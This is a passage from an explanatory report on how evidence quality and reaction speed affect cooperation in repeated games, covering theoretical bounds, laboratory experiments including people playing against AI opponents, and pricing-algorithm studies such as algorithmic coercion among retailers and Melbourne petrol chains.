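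An honest seller would pay about 46 a day in fees, the same 11.5g as before. But now the other partner receives the money and can return it as a fixed daily wage, so nothing is lost. This works only if the evidence shows who was at fault, the parties can pay each other, and whoever collects the fees can't tamper with the record.

Even with well-aimed penalties, there is a limit to what weak evidence can do. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that in any equilibrium,

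gain from cheating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

Detectability measures how much cheating changes the probabilities of the signals. It is the squared proportional change in each signal's probability, averaged using the probabilities under honest play. Payoff variance is how much a player's payoff varies over the course of the game. It appears in the bound because a signal can deter cheating only if the player's payoff depends on it. The bound holds whether the signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects them.

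Their example is a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 1 for mutual cooperation, 2 for cheating a cooperator, −1 for being cheated and 0 for mutual cheating. A report on each player's move is correct with some fixed probability. If reports are right 90% of the time and δ is 0.9, the bound allows mutual cooperation in up to 99% of rounds. If they are right 60% of the time, it allows at most 73%. At 51%, it rules out any mutual cooperation unless δ is above 0.996.

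The possible outcomes depend on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ, the discount per move. If the ratio is very small, players behave almost as if there were no future. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that nearly every outcome better for all players than the one-shot equilibrium becomes possible if the ratio is large enough, everyone sees separate evidence about each player, and no signal is too rare.

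For the sales example with r at 0.1 per day, the ratio is between 13 and 14 whether the reviews come every hour or every minute, because a shorter interval reduces the discount and the evidence per move by about the same factor. Quicker reviews alone therefore achieve little. More sales per day would provide more evidence, and a lower r would give the future more weight. Sugaya and Wolitzky make this point by measuring patience against the pace at which information arrives instead of against the calendar. They add that very frequent play falls in the gap between their two results, where the outcome depends on details such as whether penalties can be aimed at one player.

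### Large groups

Evidence also runs short when many people share one signal. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) measures a group's evidence by its channel capacity, the most information the signal could carry about what the members did. Cooperation fails when the capacity per person is far below the discount rate, 1 − δ. This assumes that each member's outcome depends a little on independent luck.

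When sellers see only the market price, that price carries roughly the same amount of information however many sellers there are, so a group ten times as large needs a discount rate about ten times lower. Online ratings avoid this problem because each additional seller adds a separate record.

Random audits can replace watching everyone. In every round, they reveal each member's results with a small, independent probability. They do almost as well as any system with the same capacity, falling short by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the group's size.

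Punishing the whole group works far worse. One member's behaviour rarely affects whether the group's total falls below the punishment threshold, so each member has little reason to behave. Collective punishment can support cooperation only if 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large relative to the size of the group, which Sugaya and Wolitzky treat as practically impossible for large groups. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members, monitors each member's sales and can search an offender's premises and impound the syrup, and it does not seem to rely on fear of a price war to keep members in line.

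### How much evidence is enough

One way to avoid hasty punishment is to act only when a statistical test rejects the idea that the other party is honest. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) compares this with financial auditing, which investigates figures that depart too far from past trends, and with anti-doping programmes that track an athlete's biological markers over time.

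One of the two versions they propose tests continuously and limits the total chance of ever punishing an honest player. In the sales example, a simple test of this kind would compare how likely the sales record is if a partner is shirking with how likely it is if both are working. Punishing only once the record is 100 times as likely under shirking keeps the chance of a false punishment below 1%, even if the partnership lasts forever. Someone who shirks from the first day would be punished after about five days on average. That is soon enough for the easiest payoffs, where the lag can be as long as 9.2 days at r = 0.1 per day, but too late for the hardest, where the limit is 2.2 days.

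Capitaine and colleagues warn that the continuous version deters only players who cheat in the same way throughout. In the simple test, for example, a month of honest sales builds up so much favourable evidence that a partner who then begins to shirk could carry on for about seven weeks, on average, before the odds reach 100 to 1.

Their other version examines the record in separate batches, so good behaviour in one batch earns no credit in the next. It can deter any pattern of cheating, but it puts no overall limit on false punishment. With a 1% risk of error in each batch, an honest player has a 63% chance of being wrongly punished at least once in 100 batches.

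### When no response time works

Evidence sets a lower limit on useful response time, and the cheater's gain sets an upper one. Return to the two sales partners whose behaviour stays fixed between reviews, and let the punishment be permanent mutual cheating. A review every d days can support cooperation if

e^(rd) − 1 ≤ [(10 − y)q − (x − y)p]/(x − 10).

With perfect evidence, q is 1 and p is 0, so the condition reduces to the earlier upper limit on delay. The table gives the workable range when r is 0.1 per day and the bad signal is a review period with no sale.

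| x | y | Shortest workable review | Longest workable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 6.4 hours | 46 hours |
| 18 | 4 | 11.5 hours | 34 hours |
| 14 | 8 | 18 hours | 25 hours |
| 18 | 8 | none | none |

The upper limits are so low partly because the test checks only whether the partner made any sales. Over two days, a shirking partner has an 86% chance of making at least one sale and escaping punishment. Counting the sales instead raises the upper limit in the first row to more than eight days.

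No sales target works in the last row, because by the time there are enough sales to distinguish a cheat from an unlucky partner, the cheat has gained more than the punishment can take away. For any review period to work, the partnership would have to last about 22 days on average instead of ten, or sales would have to arrive a little over twice as fast, with honest partners still making three times as many as cheats. A faster computer would help only if it also found new evidence, such as a record of the hours each partner worked.

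Gathering evidence can also cost more than an agreement is worth. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a voluntary agreement between two countries to pause work on the most advanced AI. Either country might resume in secret, and the other must find out in time to respond. The less time there is, the more monitoring it takes to deter a secret advance. In the paper's example, which relies on assumed payoffs and an illustrative calibration, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth when less than 6.89 months are available.

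At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so by month 24 that country would need only 5.74 months. The agreement stops being sustainable at month 18.9, although neither country has cheated and the gap between their AI systems has not changed. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones that point to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

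## Laboratory experiments on reaction speed and cooperation

In laboratory games between two people, cooperation rises sharply when both can respond to a breach quickly and each can see exactly what the other is doing. The benefit is smaller in groups, and one experiment with noisy evidence found no benefit.

### The 60-second prisoner's dilemma

Friedman and Oprea paired students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for 60-second games of the prisoner's dilemma. The pairings were anonymous and changed after every game, so players had little chance to build a reputation. Each session had 32 games, eight with each of the four payoff pairs used in the earlier calculations. If both players cooperated for the full minute, each earned 10 points, or 50 cents.

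In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and cheating at any moment, and the other player's screen showed the change almost at once. A second version split the minute into eight subperiods of 7.5 seconds, and players saw each other's choices only at the end of each subperiod. In the one-shot version, players didn't see each other's choices until the minute was over, and only their final choices counted. The possible earnings were the same in all three versions.

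The table shows the median share of time that both players cooperated, leaving out the first 12 games, when people were still learning.

| x | y | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All games | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

The payoffs had little effect on cooperation when players could respond at once, but a large effect with eight subperiods. Making the punishment milder, by raising y from 4 to 8, reduced cooperation more than increasing the temptation to defect did. Milder punishment also had the more harmful effect in the calculations of the longest tolerable lag.

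The computer chose each player's opening move at random, so about a quarter of games began with both cooperating. From any other start, one player had to cooperate first and earn nothing until the other followed. In the continuous version, 95% of these pairs reached mutual cooperation, in a median time of 2.9 seconds. Three-quarters of pairs were still cooperating with about five seconds left, and half with about one second left.

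When one player cheated, the other typically retaliated in 0.62 seconds, but the punishment was much milder than in the textbook trigger strategy, where it is permanent. When the cheating happened before the last ten seconds, the cheater was the first to return to cooperation in 82% of cases, and the victim made the first conciliatory move in another 16%.

### Why a fast response removes the temptation

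Suppose x is 18 and y is 4. A player who cheats earns an extra 8 points per minute until the partner responds. If that takes 0.62 seconds, the gain is 0.08 points, or 0.4 cents. The player then loses 0.1 points for every second of mutual cheating, so cheating makes money only if less than about a second and a half remains.

With eight subperiods, the cheater keeps the advantage for 7.5 seconds and gains one point. Cheating is then worthwhile in either of the last two subperiods. The backward reasoning from the last round, described earlier, is also weaker in continuous play, because a player who cheats one step before the other gains less than a tenth of a point, compared with up to one point with eight subperiods.

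Fast responses also reduce how much a player loses by offering to cooperate. A player who stops cheating first loses 4 points per minute until the other follows. The total loss is 0.04 points if the other player takes 0.62 seconds to follow and half a point if they take a full subperiod.

Friedman and Oprea turned this reasoning into a formula. They assumed that players ignore very small losses and that the times at which they plan to stop cooperating are spread evenly over the last part of the game. The median share of time in mutual cooperation should then be

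1 − √2 xτ/(10 − y),

where τ is the response lag as a share of the game. If the result is negative, the prediction is no cooperation.

They tested the formula in new sessions with x at 18, y at 4 and subperiods of six lengths. It predicts no cooperation with subperiods of 30 or 15 seconds, 47% with 7.5 seconds, 72% with four, 86% with two and 93% with one. Cooperation never developed at the two longest lengths. It then rose almost linearly as the subperiods shortened, staying close to the predictions. With one-second subperiods, it nearly matched the level in continuous play.

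The new sessions are stronger evidence than the original ones, because Friedman and Oprea had devised the formula to explain the original results. But the explanation depends on players ignoring tiny gains. A student may not bother to time a betrayal to gain 0.4 cents, but software that maximises its earnings exactly would, and a person playing for much higher stakes might.

### Removing the human reaction lag

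Shorter subperiods reduce the response lag but also give players more moves. In *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, Calford and Oprea (2017) separated these effects by letting people act at any moment and varying how much of the game passed before they could react. Calford's doctoral thesis (2016) gives the details.

The experiment, with 274 students at the University of British Columbia, used a game in which two players each choose when to enter a market. Players who enter together earn the most, 36 points each, if they do so 40% of the way through the game. Entering together at the start earns them only 20 each. A player who enters shortly before the other earns more, and the other earns less, so both are tempted to go early. Players can protect cooperation by quickly following the other into the market.

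To remove the reaction lag, the software stopped the game clock for five seconds whenever a player entered. If the other player followed during the pause, the game treated the two entries as simultaneous. In other versions the clock kept running, and people took their usual half-second or so to react. Calford and Oprea varied how much that delay mattered by making the game last 10, 60 or 280 seconds. They also ran a 60-second game divided into four-second steps.

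| Version | Lag as a share of the game | Median entry time, as a share of the game | Points each if both enter then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-second steps | 6.7% | 0% | 20 |
| 10-second game | 5% | 2% | 22 |
| 60-second game | 0.8% | 19% | 32 |
| 280-second game | 0.2% | 33% | 35 |
| Clock stops at each entry | none | 39% | 36 |

(The entry times for the four versions without steps are estimates that allow for players whose opponents entered before they had planned to.)

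People waited longer to enter as the lag became a smaller part of the game, although standard theory predicts that strictly rational players would enter immediately if there were any lag. They reacted no faster in the 280-second game than in the 10-second one, but each half-second mattered less. Slowing down the activity can therefore protect cooperation even if nobody reacts faster.

When Calford and Oprea cut the reward for entering first, players in the version with four-second steps waited until about 20% of the game had passed instead of entering at once. The same cut made no difference in the version where the clock stopped, because no player could get ahead of an opponent there.

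Calford and Oprea attribute the gradual change to uncertainty about the other player. If you think your opponent is equally likely to enter now or to wait for the 40% mark, entering now is the better choice from the start of the 10-second game, but only after 20% of the 60-second game and 31% of the 280-second game. People actually entered close to these times. With a shorter lag, you lose less by trusting someone who turns out not to be waiting.

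They also found that a simple rule, choosing the action that minimises the worst possible regret, fits both their own results and those of Friedman and Oprea. They picked this explanation after seeing their main results, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

In a blog post, *Continuous vs. Discrete Time*, Calford suggests that models with instant reactions should suit high-frequency trading, while models with separate rounds should suit negotiations over a house, where a reply can take days. But as with the limits calculated earlier, the lag matters relative to the length of the dealings, so a two-day reply is quick in a negotiation that will take a year.

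### Groups and noisy evidence

In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. Everyone does well if all contribute, but each member does better by keeping their own money. Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2012), in *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment*, had groups of four play the game either in continuous time or at fixed moments. Continuous time helped cooperation less than it had in simpler games, which they attribute to widespread coordination problems.

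One likely reason is that a member of a group cannot punish only the person who cheated. Someone who stops contributing in response also hurts the two who did nothing wrong, and they may mistake the punishment for more cheating. When the players could talk freely, the coordination problems disappeared and the median player contributed everything, with no decline over time. Talking freely was less than half as effective when people could act only at fixed moments, so speed and conversation seem to work best together.

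Fast responses should also help less when players cannot be sure what happened, because they may hastily punish a partner who cooperated. Evdokimov and Rahman tested this with 248 students at the University of Minnesota. The players never saw each other's choices, only a line on a graph that went up or down once per move. The line had a 75% chance of going up if both players cooperated and a 50% chance otherwise.

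In the main version, each move lasted 0.15 seconds, too short for a person to respond to each one. In the slow version, each move lasted one second, long enough for people to respond between moves. People cooperated about 56% of the time in the main version and 53% in the slow one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimate is imprecise and is compatible with a fall of about ten percentage points or a rise of about five.

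The two versions may also have differed less than they seem to. By the 100-to-1 standard of evidence used in the sales example, identifying a player who cheats from the start would take about 32 moves on average. Those moves take five seconds in the main version and 32 seconds in the slow one, but matches averaged 700 moves in both, so they make up under 5% of a match either way. A half-second reaction adds only three or four moves in the main version and less than one in the slow version. Most of the lag comes from gathering evidence, which takes the same number of moves at either speed.

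Delaying the evidence did clearer harm. Cooperation fell by about ten percentage points when the graph appeared only every 15 seconds. Letting players tell each other their plans raised cooperation by about 11 points. People may need frequent feedback to keep cooperating, even when each piece of it is weak evidence.

### People playing against machines

Two experiments from 2026 put people against AI opponents, but neither gave the AI a speed advantage.

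In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each participant played seven games, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. One group could not talk to the AI, a second could chat with it before each game, and a third could chat with it before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round instead.

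People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat before each game and 85% with a chat before every round. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points less with a human than with the AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The groups with and without chat played at different universities, and so did the groups that chatted with the AI and with a human. The difference in universities could explain a gap as small as eight points, but it is unlikely to explain a jump from 49% to 84%.

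People also seemed to rely less on retaliation against the AI. When players could chat before every round, copying the partner's last move was the strategy that best described 40% of those facing a human. Almost nobody facing the AI played this way, and unconditional cooperation best described 40% of them. But the AI rarely cheated first, so many who looked unconditionally cooperative may have had nothing to punish. Across the experiment, people who threatened to punish cheating followed through only about half the time when their partner cheated.

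Anwar and Georgalos's experiment shows how people cooperate with an AI when neither side can act before the other. Both sides chose simultaneously in each round and could respond to a breach in the next, so faster computing could not have let the AI make extra moves before the person could respond. The AI may even have been the slower side. Anwar and Georgalos allowed 120 seconds for each chat with it, compared with 40 seconds for chats between people, to make up for delays in processing its replies.

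Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *People escalate against a competitor labelled human*, studied a real-time bidding contest. Two players bid for 100 points in steps of five, and both paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize. A player who was behind lost the round by giving up or by doing nothing for ten seconds. The 1,395 participants, all UK residents, each played 30 rounds against one opponent, either another person or one of two AI agents.

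Telling bidders that they might face a human raised the typical final price by 6.7 points, and telling them that they might face an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8. Both players in a pair could profit by keeping prices low and taking turns winning. Both did profit in about 15% of human pairs, compared with 5% of pairs that included an AI. Ferraz and Houf had trained both agents on the play of 206 human pairs. Both players had finished ahead in only 28 of those pairs, so the agents had few examples of this kind of cooperation to learn from.

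Ferraz and Houf also examined 137,356 decisions by players who had just fallen behind, to see whether they were more likely to keep bidding after a fast bid or a slow one. Among people who faced a human and had no description of the opponent, speed made almost no difference. A bid that was one standard deviation faster lowered the chance of continuing by an estimated 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point either way. Describing the opponent did not detectably change this. An earlier draft had found a small reaction to speed when people thought they might face a human, but a revised analysis that accounted more closely for the price and the round did not find it.

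These results cover only differences in speed within the normal human range. Ferraz and Houf built the agents to bid at a human pace, and the agents turned out to be slower than people. The researchers also did not assign opponents' speeds at random, so fast and slow bidders may have differed in other ways. The experiment therefore cannot show how people would respond to an opponent that always bids within a millisecond.

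### Unequal reaction times

We found no experiment that gives the two players different reaction lags. Friedman and Oprea shortened the subperiods for both players, Calford and Oprea stopped or slowed the clock for both, and the language-model games described earlier also used equal delays. These studies show that players cooperate less when both are slow to react, but they don't test what happens when only one is slow.

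A player's incentive to cheat depends mainly on how fast the other player responds. When a program plays a person, the program has a stronger incentive to cheat than the person does, because the person takes longer to retaliate. An experiment that changes both players' response times at once cannot separate the effect of each.

The game that Anwar and Georgalos used could be adapted to test the effect of mismatched speeds. With its payoffs and an 80% chance of another round, permanent retaliation can still deter cheating if the victim learns of a breach up to three rounds late, but not four. An experimenter could delay the news for the human player only, then see whether the AI starts to cheat when the delay reaches four rounds. The AI might not, since it rarely cheated first in the original game. A model trained to maximise its own score would be a tougher test.

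Friedman and Oprea recorded something close to a speed mismatch. One player switched to cheating for an instant and switched back before the opponent reacted, gaining a fraction of a cent. The player did this many more times over about six seconds, stopped when the opponent cheated back, and started again later in the game.

A program could cheat in short bursts more systematically. If x were 18 and it cheated for half of every second without any response, it would average 14 points per minute instead of 10, and its partner would average 5. The opponent in the experiment was too slow to answer a single burst, but could see the pattern on a graph of both players' moves and retaliated against it. One pair is very little evidence, but it suggests that a slow player with a clear record of moves can still punish repeated small breaches, but not one breach that gains enough to be worth losing the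 whole relationship.

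## What happens when only one side is fast

Economists have studied mismatched speeds most closely among sellers who compete on price. Two shops selling similar goods earn more if both keep their prices high, but each can win customers by undercutting the other. For the shops, keeping prices high is cooperation and undercutting is cheating, although their customers would prefer the lower prices.

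Suppose one of two shops can change its prices much more often than the other. The fast shop can respond to a price cut before the slow shop can change its price again, so the slow shop gains little by cutting. The slow shop's threat to retaliate is weaker because its response comes late and costs the fast shop less. Brown and MacKay modelled this situation in an early draft, *Collusion and Coercion with Naive Rivals* (2023), and developed it further in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025).

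### Punishment within the week

In the draft's model, both firms set a price at the start of each period, say a week. The slow firm has to keep its price all week. The fast firm sees that price and can change its own after a fraction α of the week has passed. If α is 1, the fast firm has no advantage, and if α is 0, it reacts instantly. A shop that reprices daily has an α of 1/7 against a shop that reprices weekly. (The 2025 paper uses the letter α for the speed advantage, which is one minus the α used here.)

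Suppose neither firm has any costs, and a firm that charges p while the other charges q sells ½(1 − 2p + q) units. This is the draft's demand formula with d, its measure of how similar the products are, set at 2. The firm's profit is

½p(1 − 2p + q).

A firm's best reply to its rival's price q is p = (1 + q)/4. If both firms set their prices once and at the same time, each charges 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111. If they form a cartel to maximise their joint profit, each charges 1/2 and earns 1/8, or 0.125. A firm that cheats while its rival charges 1/2 earns the most by charging 3/8, which gives it 9/64, or about 0.1406.

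These three profits take the places of y, 10 and x in the condition for the trigger strategy. With equal speeds, the cartel price therefore holds if

δ ≥ (0.1406 − 0.125)/(0.1406 − 0.1111) ≈ 0.53,

where δ applies from one week to the next.

Now let the fast firm react partway through the week. It starts at 1/2 and stays there if the slow firm also charges 1/2. Otherwise it switches to its best reply, (1 + p)/4. A slow firm that cheats by charging p earns ½p(3/2 − 2p) for a fraction α of the week and ½p(5/4 − 7p/4) for the rest, which adds up to

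p[(5 + α) − (7 + α)p]/8.

The best price for cheating is (5 + α)/[2(7 + α)], and it brings in (5 + α)²/[32(7 + α)]. Cheating fails to pay even within the week if this is no more than 1/8, which means

(5 + α)² ≤ 4(7 + α), or α² + 6α − 3 ≤ 0, or α ≤ 2√3 − 3 ≈ 0.46.

If the fast firm can react within about three and a quarter days, even a slow firm that cares only about this week's profit prefers the cartel price. The table shows how the slow firm's temptation shrinks as the fast firm gets faster. The last column gives the highest price, capped at the cartel price, that both firms can charge if the slow firm ignores the future completely.

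| α | Slow firm's profit from cheating | δ the slow firm needs | Highest shared price with a short-sighted rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.133 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.112 | 0 | 0.50 |

Brown and MacKay prove that, in a wide class of markets, even a small speed advantage allows prices somewhat above the competitive level. The cutoff of 0.46 applies only to this example. It is about 0.5 when the products are less alike (d = 1). The fast firm has to be quicker when they are more alike, because undercutting then wins more customers.

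Unlike in the ordinary repeated game, the punishment arrives before the slow firm's week is over, so even a manager whose bonus depends on this week's profit will take it into account. The slow firm also doesn't need to remember what happened in earlier weeks.

### The slow firm's threat

The slow firm can punish the fast one only by returning to competitive pricing the following week. Until then, the fast firm can charge 3/8 while the slow firm charges 1/2, and earn 0.1406.

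The punishment is also milder than it would be between equally fast firms. Once cooperation has ended, the fast firm still sees the slow firm's price before setting its own. If it reacts instantly, it earns about 0.115 a week under competition, compared with 0.111 when speeds are equal. The draft's condition for the fast firm then requires a δ of at least 0.61 instead of 0.53.

That is a fairly small change. With α at 1/7, the required δ is about 0.60, which the fast firm meets if it expects the two shops to keep competing for more than about two weeks. Most shops expect to last much longer than that, so in this market a slow firm that remembers and punishes breaches can still deter a fast one.

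A short-sighted slow firm makes no such threat. If it keeps charging 1/2, nothing stops the fast firm from undercutting it every week. If it expects to be undercut, it has no reason to charge 1/2.

### Why speed needs commitment

Brown and MacKay's 2025 paper deals with this problem by adding commitment. A pricing program may change prices every few minutes, but its owner rewrites the program much less often. Between rewrites, the firm follows the rule it chose, even when breaking it would bring a quick profit. The strength of the commitment depends on the chance that the firm keeps the same program for another period, multiplied by the weight the firm gives to future profits.

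Applied to the example above, Brown and MacKay's method gives the following results when the fast firm reacts instantly and its commitment is complete.

| What the program provides | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Speed only | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.112 | 0.115 |
| Commitment only | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.115 | 0.112 |
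| Both | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.112 | 0.137 |
| For comparison, a cartel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

(In the third row, the "fast" firm has a program but no speed advantage.)

Speed alone raises prices a little because the slow firm gains less from undercutting. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose program quickly undercuts a rival by $3. The rival can't gain much by cutting its own price, because the program then lowers the retailer's price too.

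With both speed and commitment, the fast firm can earn much more. Its program charges 0.48 as long as the slow firm charges 0.53, and switches to the best reply if the slow firm charges anything else. The slow firm's best alternative is a price of 0.36, which earns it 0.112, the same as complying. The fast firm leaves its rival just enough profit to make compliance worthwhile and keeps the rest. Brown and MacKay call this outcome coercion.

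In the paper's numerical example, which uses a different demand formula, coercion raises the fast firm's profit by 61% compared with ordinary competition, while the slow firm's profit rises only from 0.75 to 0.76. Customers can be worse off than under a cartel, because the fast firm pushes its rival's price above the cartel level to make more customers switch to its own product.

A weaker advantage has smaller effects. If commitment is complete, the fast firm in their example earns more than its half of the cartel's profit when α is below about 0.5, and it pushes the rival's price above the cartel's when α is below about 0.2. When α is above about 0.6, the slow firm earns more than the fast one.

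The result holds under several changes to the assumptions. With ten slow rivals, prices are still 18% above the competitive level. If a slow rival cares about the future, coercion remains possible but is no longer the only possible outcome, because the rival can keep a record of what the fast firm has done and base its own behaviour on it, which gives it more ways to resist.

### A rival that sees only its own profits

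So far the slow firm has known how the fast firm's program works, but it doesn't need to. Suppose it tries different prices and moves towards those that bring in more money, as many online shops do in pricing experiments.

Sudden punishments could confuse the slow firm, so the draft gives the fast firm a smoother rule. The fast firm starts each week at the cartel price of 1/2. If the slow firm charges less, the fast firm cuts its price by 1/(1 − α) times the difference, where α is the fraction of the week that passes before it reacts. A firm that reacts after half the week cuts by two cents for every cent of undercutting, and one that reacts after a day cuts by about 1.17 cents. A firm that reacts instantly only has to match the rival's price.

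In the example, the slow firm's profit over the whole week is then ½p(1 − p), whatever α is, which rises until p reaches 1/2 and falls after that. The slow firm's experiments therefore lead it to the cartel price, even if it has never looked at its rival. It learns that low prices earn less without learning that another firm's program is the reason.

The fast firm can use a similar rule to favour itself. Brown and MacKay simulated a rival that started below the competitive price and adjusted its price according to its last two results. With α at 0.3, prices settled above the competitive level after about 20 periods, or five months for a shop that reprices weekly. Random changes in demand made prices move less regularly but didn't change the average level they reached. The simulations assume that the fast firm never changes its rule, and that the slow firm never works out what is happening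 or buys a faster program.

Firms can buy faster pricing software without much difficulty. Brown and MacKay mention one provider whose basic service updates prices hourly and whose premium version reacts to competitors within 90 seconds.

### Prices at five American retailers

Some online retailers change prices much faster than their competitors. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They don't say which retailer is which, but two of the five could change prices within an hour. Another changed them once a day, early in the morning, and the other two once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

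The two fastest retailers reacted to the slowest. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the fastest retailer made about 13% more price changes than usual to the same product over the next three days, and the second fastest made 34% more. Brown and MacKay compared these weeks with those in which the slow retailer could have changed the price but didn't. They found no similar increase before the slow retailer's change, which makes it less likely that all the retailers were responding to the same news.

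The reaction took about 48 to 72 hours, much longer than the retailers' software needed to change a price. Brown and MacKay suggest that collecting and processing rivals' prices may take time. The measured α, the lag as a share of the slow retailer's week, was between 0.29 and 0.43, well above zero. It was below the 0.46 cutoff in the worked example, but real customers may respond to prices quite differently from those in the example.

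Faster retailers also charged less. For identical products, the daily retailer's prices were about 10% above the fastest retailer's, and the weekly retailers' prices about 30% above. This fits the theory's prediction that the fast firm usually undercuts the slow one, but retailers differ in many other ways that affect what they can charge. Using a model fitted to these data, Brown and MacKay estimate that unequal pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and reduced the benefit to consumers by 4%. The model leaves out coercion and includes only the milder effect of speed, in which the fast firm always makes its best reply.

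Nobody has yet shown that a particular firm uses coercion as the 2025 paper describes it. MacKay told Gelman (2026), in *What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more expensive?*, that the research did not explore which companies do so, although he thought it quite possible in several industries, including online retail and petrol.

Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, summarises a related lawsuit, in which the US Federal Trade Commission claims that Amazon built a tool called Project Nessie to predict when other online shops would follow a price increase. The tool allegedly raised prices when it predicted that they would follow, kept the increase if they did, and earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. A judge refused to dismiss the claim in September 2024. The alleged scheme depended on rivals whose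 programs copied Amazon's prices automatically. Schwartz calls these programs gullible because they follow a competitor's price without considering anything else. Such programs may be fast, so a party that reacts quickly can still be easy to exploit if it is predictable.

High prices alone are also poor evidence of threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, a 2024 paper on sellers that deploy their algorithms one after the other, shows that prices can rise above the competitive level even when neither algorithm contains an explicit threat and each seller is trying to maximise its own revenue. Stephanie Assad and colleagues, whom Brown and MacKay cite, found that in German petrol markets with two competing stations, prices rose only when both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. This finding doesn't fit a theory in which one fast firm is enough to raise prices.

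### The petrol chain that lost sight of its rivals

The best evidence on a change in relative speed comes from petrol stations in Melbourne, where one of five large chains lost its fast access to the others' prices (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, 2025).

All five chains had subscribed to a service called Informed Sources, which showed them the price at every station in one another's networks, updated every 15 or 30 minutes. Drivers couldn't see this data. In 2014 the Australian competition regulator took the chains and the service to court, alleging that a chain could use the service to propose a price increase, watch whether the others followed, and punish them if they didn't. The regulator believed that fast monitoring was helping the chains cooperate at drivers' expense.

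The case settled in December 2015, and one of the chains, Coles, left the service the following April. The regulator called this an extremely positive step for competition. But Informed Sources immediately began sending people to most of Coles's stations once a day to record prices, which it passed on to the other four chains. Those chains could still see Coles's prices, but Coles could no longer see theirs as quickly or in as much detail.

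Competition weakened. Coles's margin, the difference between its retail price and the wholesale price, rose by an average of 5.9 cents a litre, and its rivals' margins rose by 3.4 cents. Byrne and colleagues put these increases at around 50%. They cite a rise of about the same size in Perth, where the same chains had earlier moved to more coordinated pricing.

The daily pattern of prices helps to explain the change. Petrol prices in Melbourne move in cycles. The chains raise them sharply and then undercut one another a little each day until the margin has almost gone. After leaving the service, Coles changed its prices far less often. Its stations averaged 0.5 price cuts in the first tenth of a cycle, down from 1.7. Coles also stopped cutting when its margin was about 5.5 cents, whereas before it had cut until it had no margin left. Its rivals cut their prices as often as before, but in smaller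 steps.

Byrne and colleagues argue that Coles was committed to its own prices because it couldn't see its rivals' prices. Since Coles couldn't react quickly, its rivals could count on its price staying the same for a while. They had less need to cut their prices to stay below it, and Coles knew that they would see any increase and partly match it.

In their simplest model, two stations stand at opposite ends of a road, and drivers choose between them by price and distance. When one station raises its price by two cents, the other's best reply is to raise its own by one cent. If both set their prices at the same time, a station that raises its price by two cents opens a two-cent gap and loses customers in proportion. If the other station sees the increase and follows, the gap is only one cent and the first station loses half as many customers, so it chooses a higher price.

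The slow station gains less from this than the fast one. In the model, when the slow station moves first instead of both moving at the same time, its profit rises by 12.5% and the fast station's by 56%. In Melbourne, the estimated profit increase was 4% for Coles and between 38% and 77% for its rivals. Coles lost many customers because of its higher prices. In a survey of drivers, the share who usually bought from Coles fell from 44% in 2015 to 30% in 2017. Across the chains, profits rose by an estimated A$33 million a year.

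The price data are detailed and the change lasted for years, so the evidence that margins increased is fairly convincing. The survey had fewer than 200 Melbourne respondents each year, and the profit figures depend on a model of where drivers buy petrol. Coles also left the service across the whole country, so there was no unaffected city to use as a comparison. Its prices began to move away from its rivals' in March 2016, a month before its contract ended, and the researchers don't know exactly why. Two of the researchers had worked for the regulator on the case, and a third had worked for 7-Eleven, one of the chains.

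Nothing in the Melbourne data suggests that the fast chains coerced Coles into charging more by threatening it. The drop in how often Coles changed its prices fits the commitment explanation better. But both explanations predict a high price at the slow firm and a much larger gain for the fast firms, so we can't tell the explanations apart from those two facts alone.

Some firms might choose to be slow for the same reason. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) finds that a firm may prefer a slow pricing algorithm because it keeps prices high for longer, particularly where customers are loyal or capacity is limited. But slowness may stop being useful if several firms are slow. The University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026) describes early follow-up work by de Roos and his colleagues suggesting that leaving more than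 one firm uninformed could disrupt coordination and benefit drivers.

### People facing AI agents

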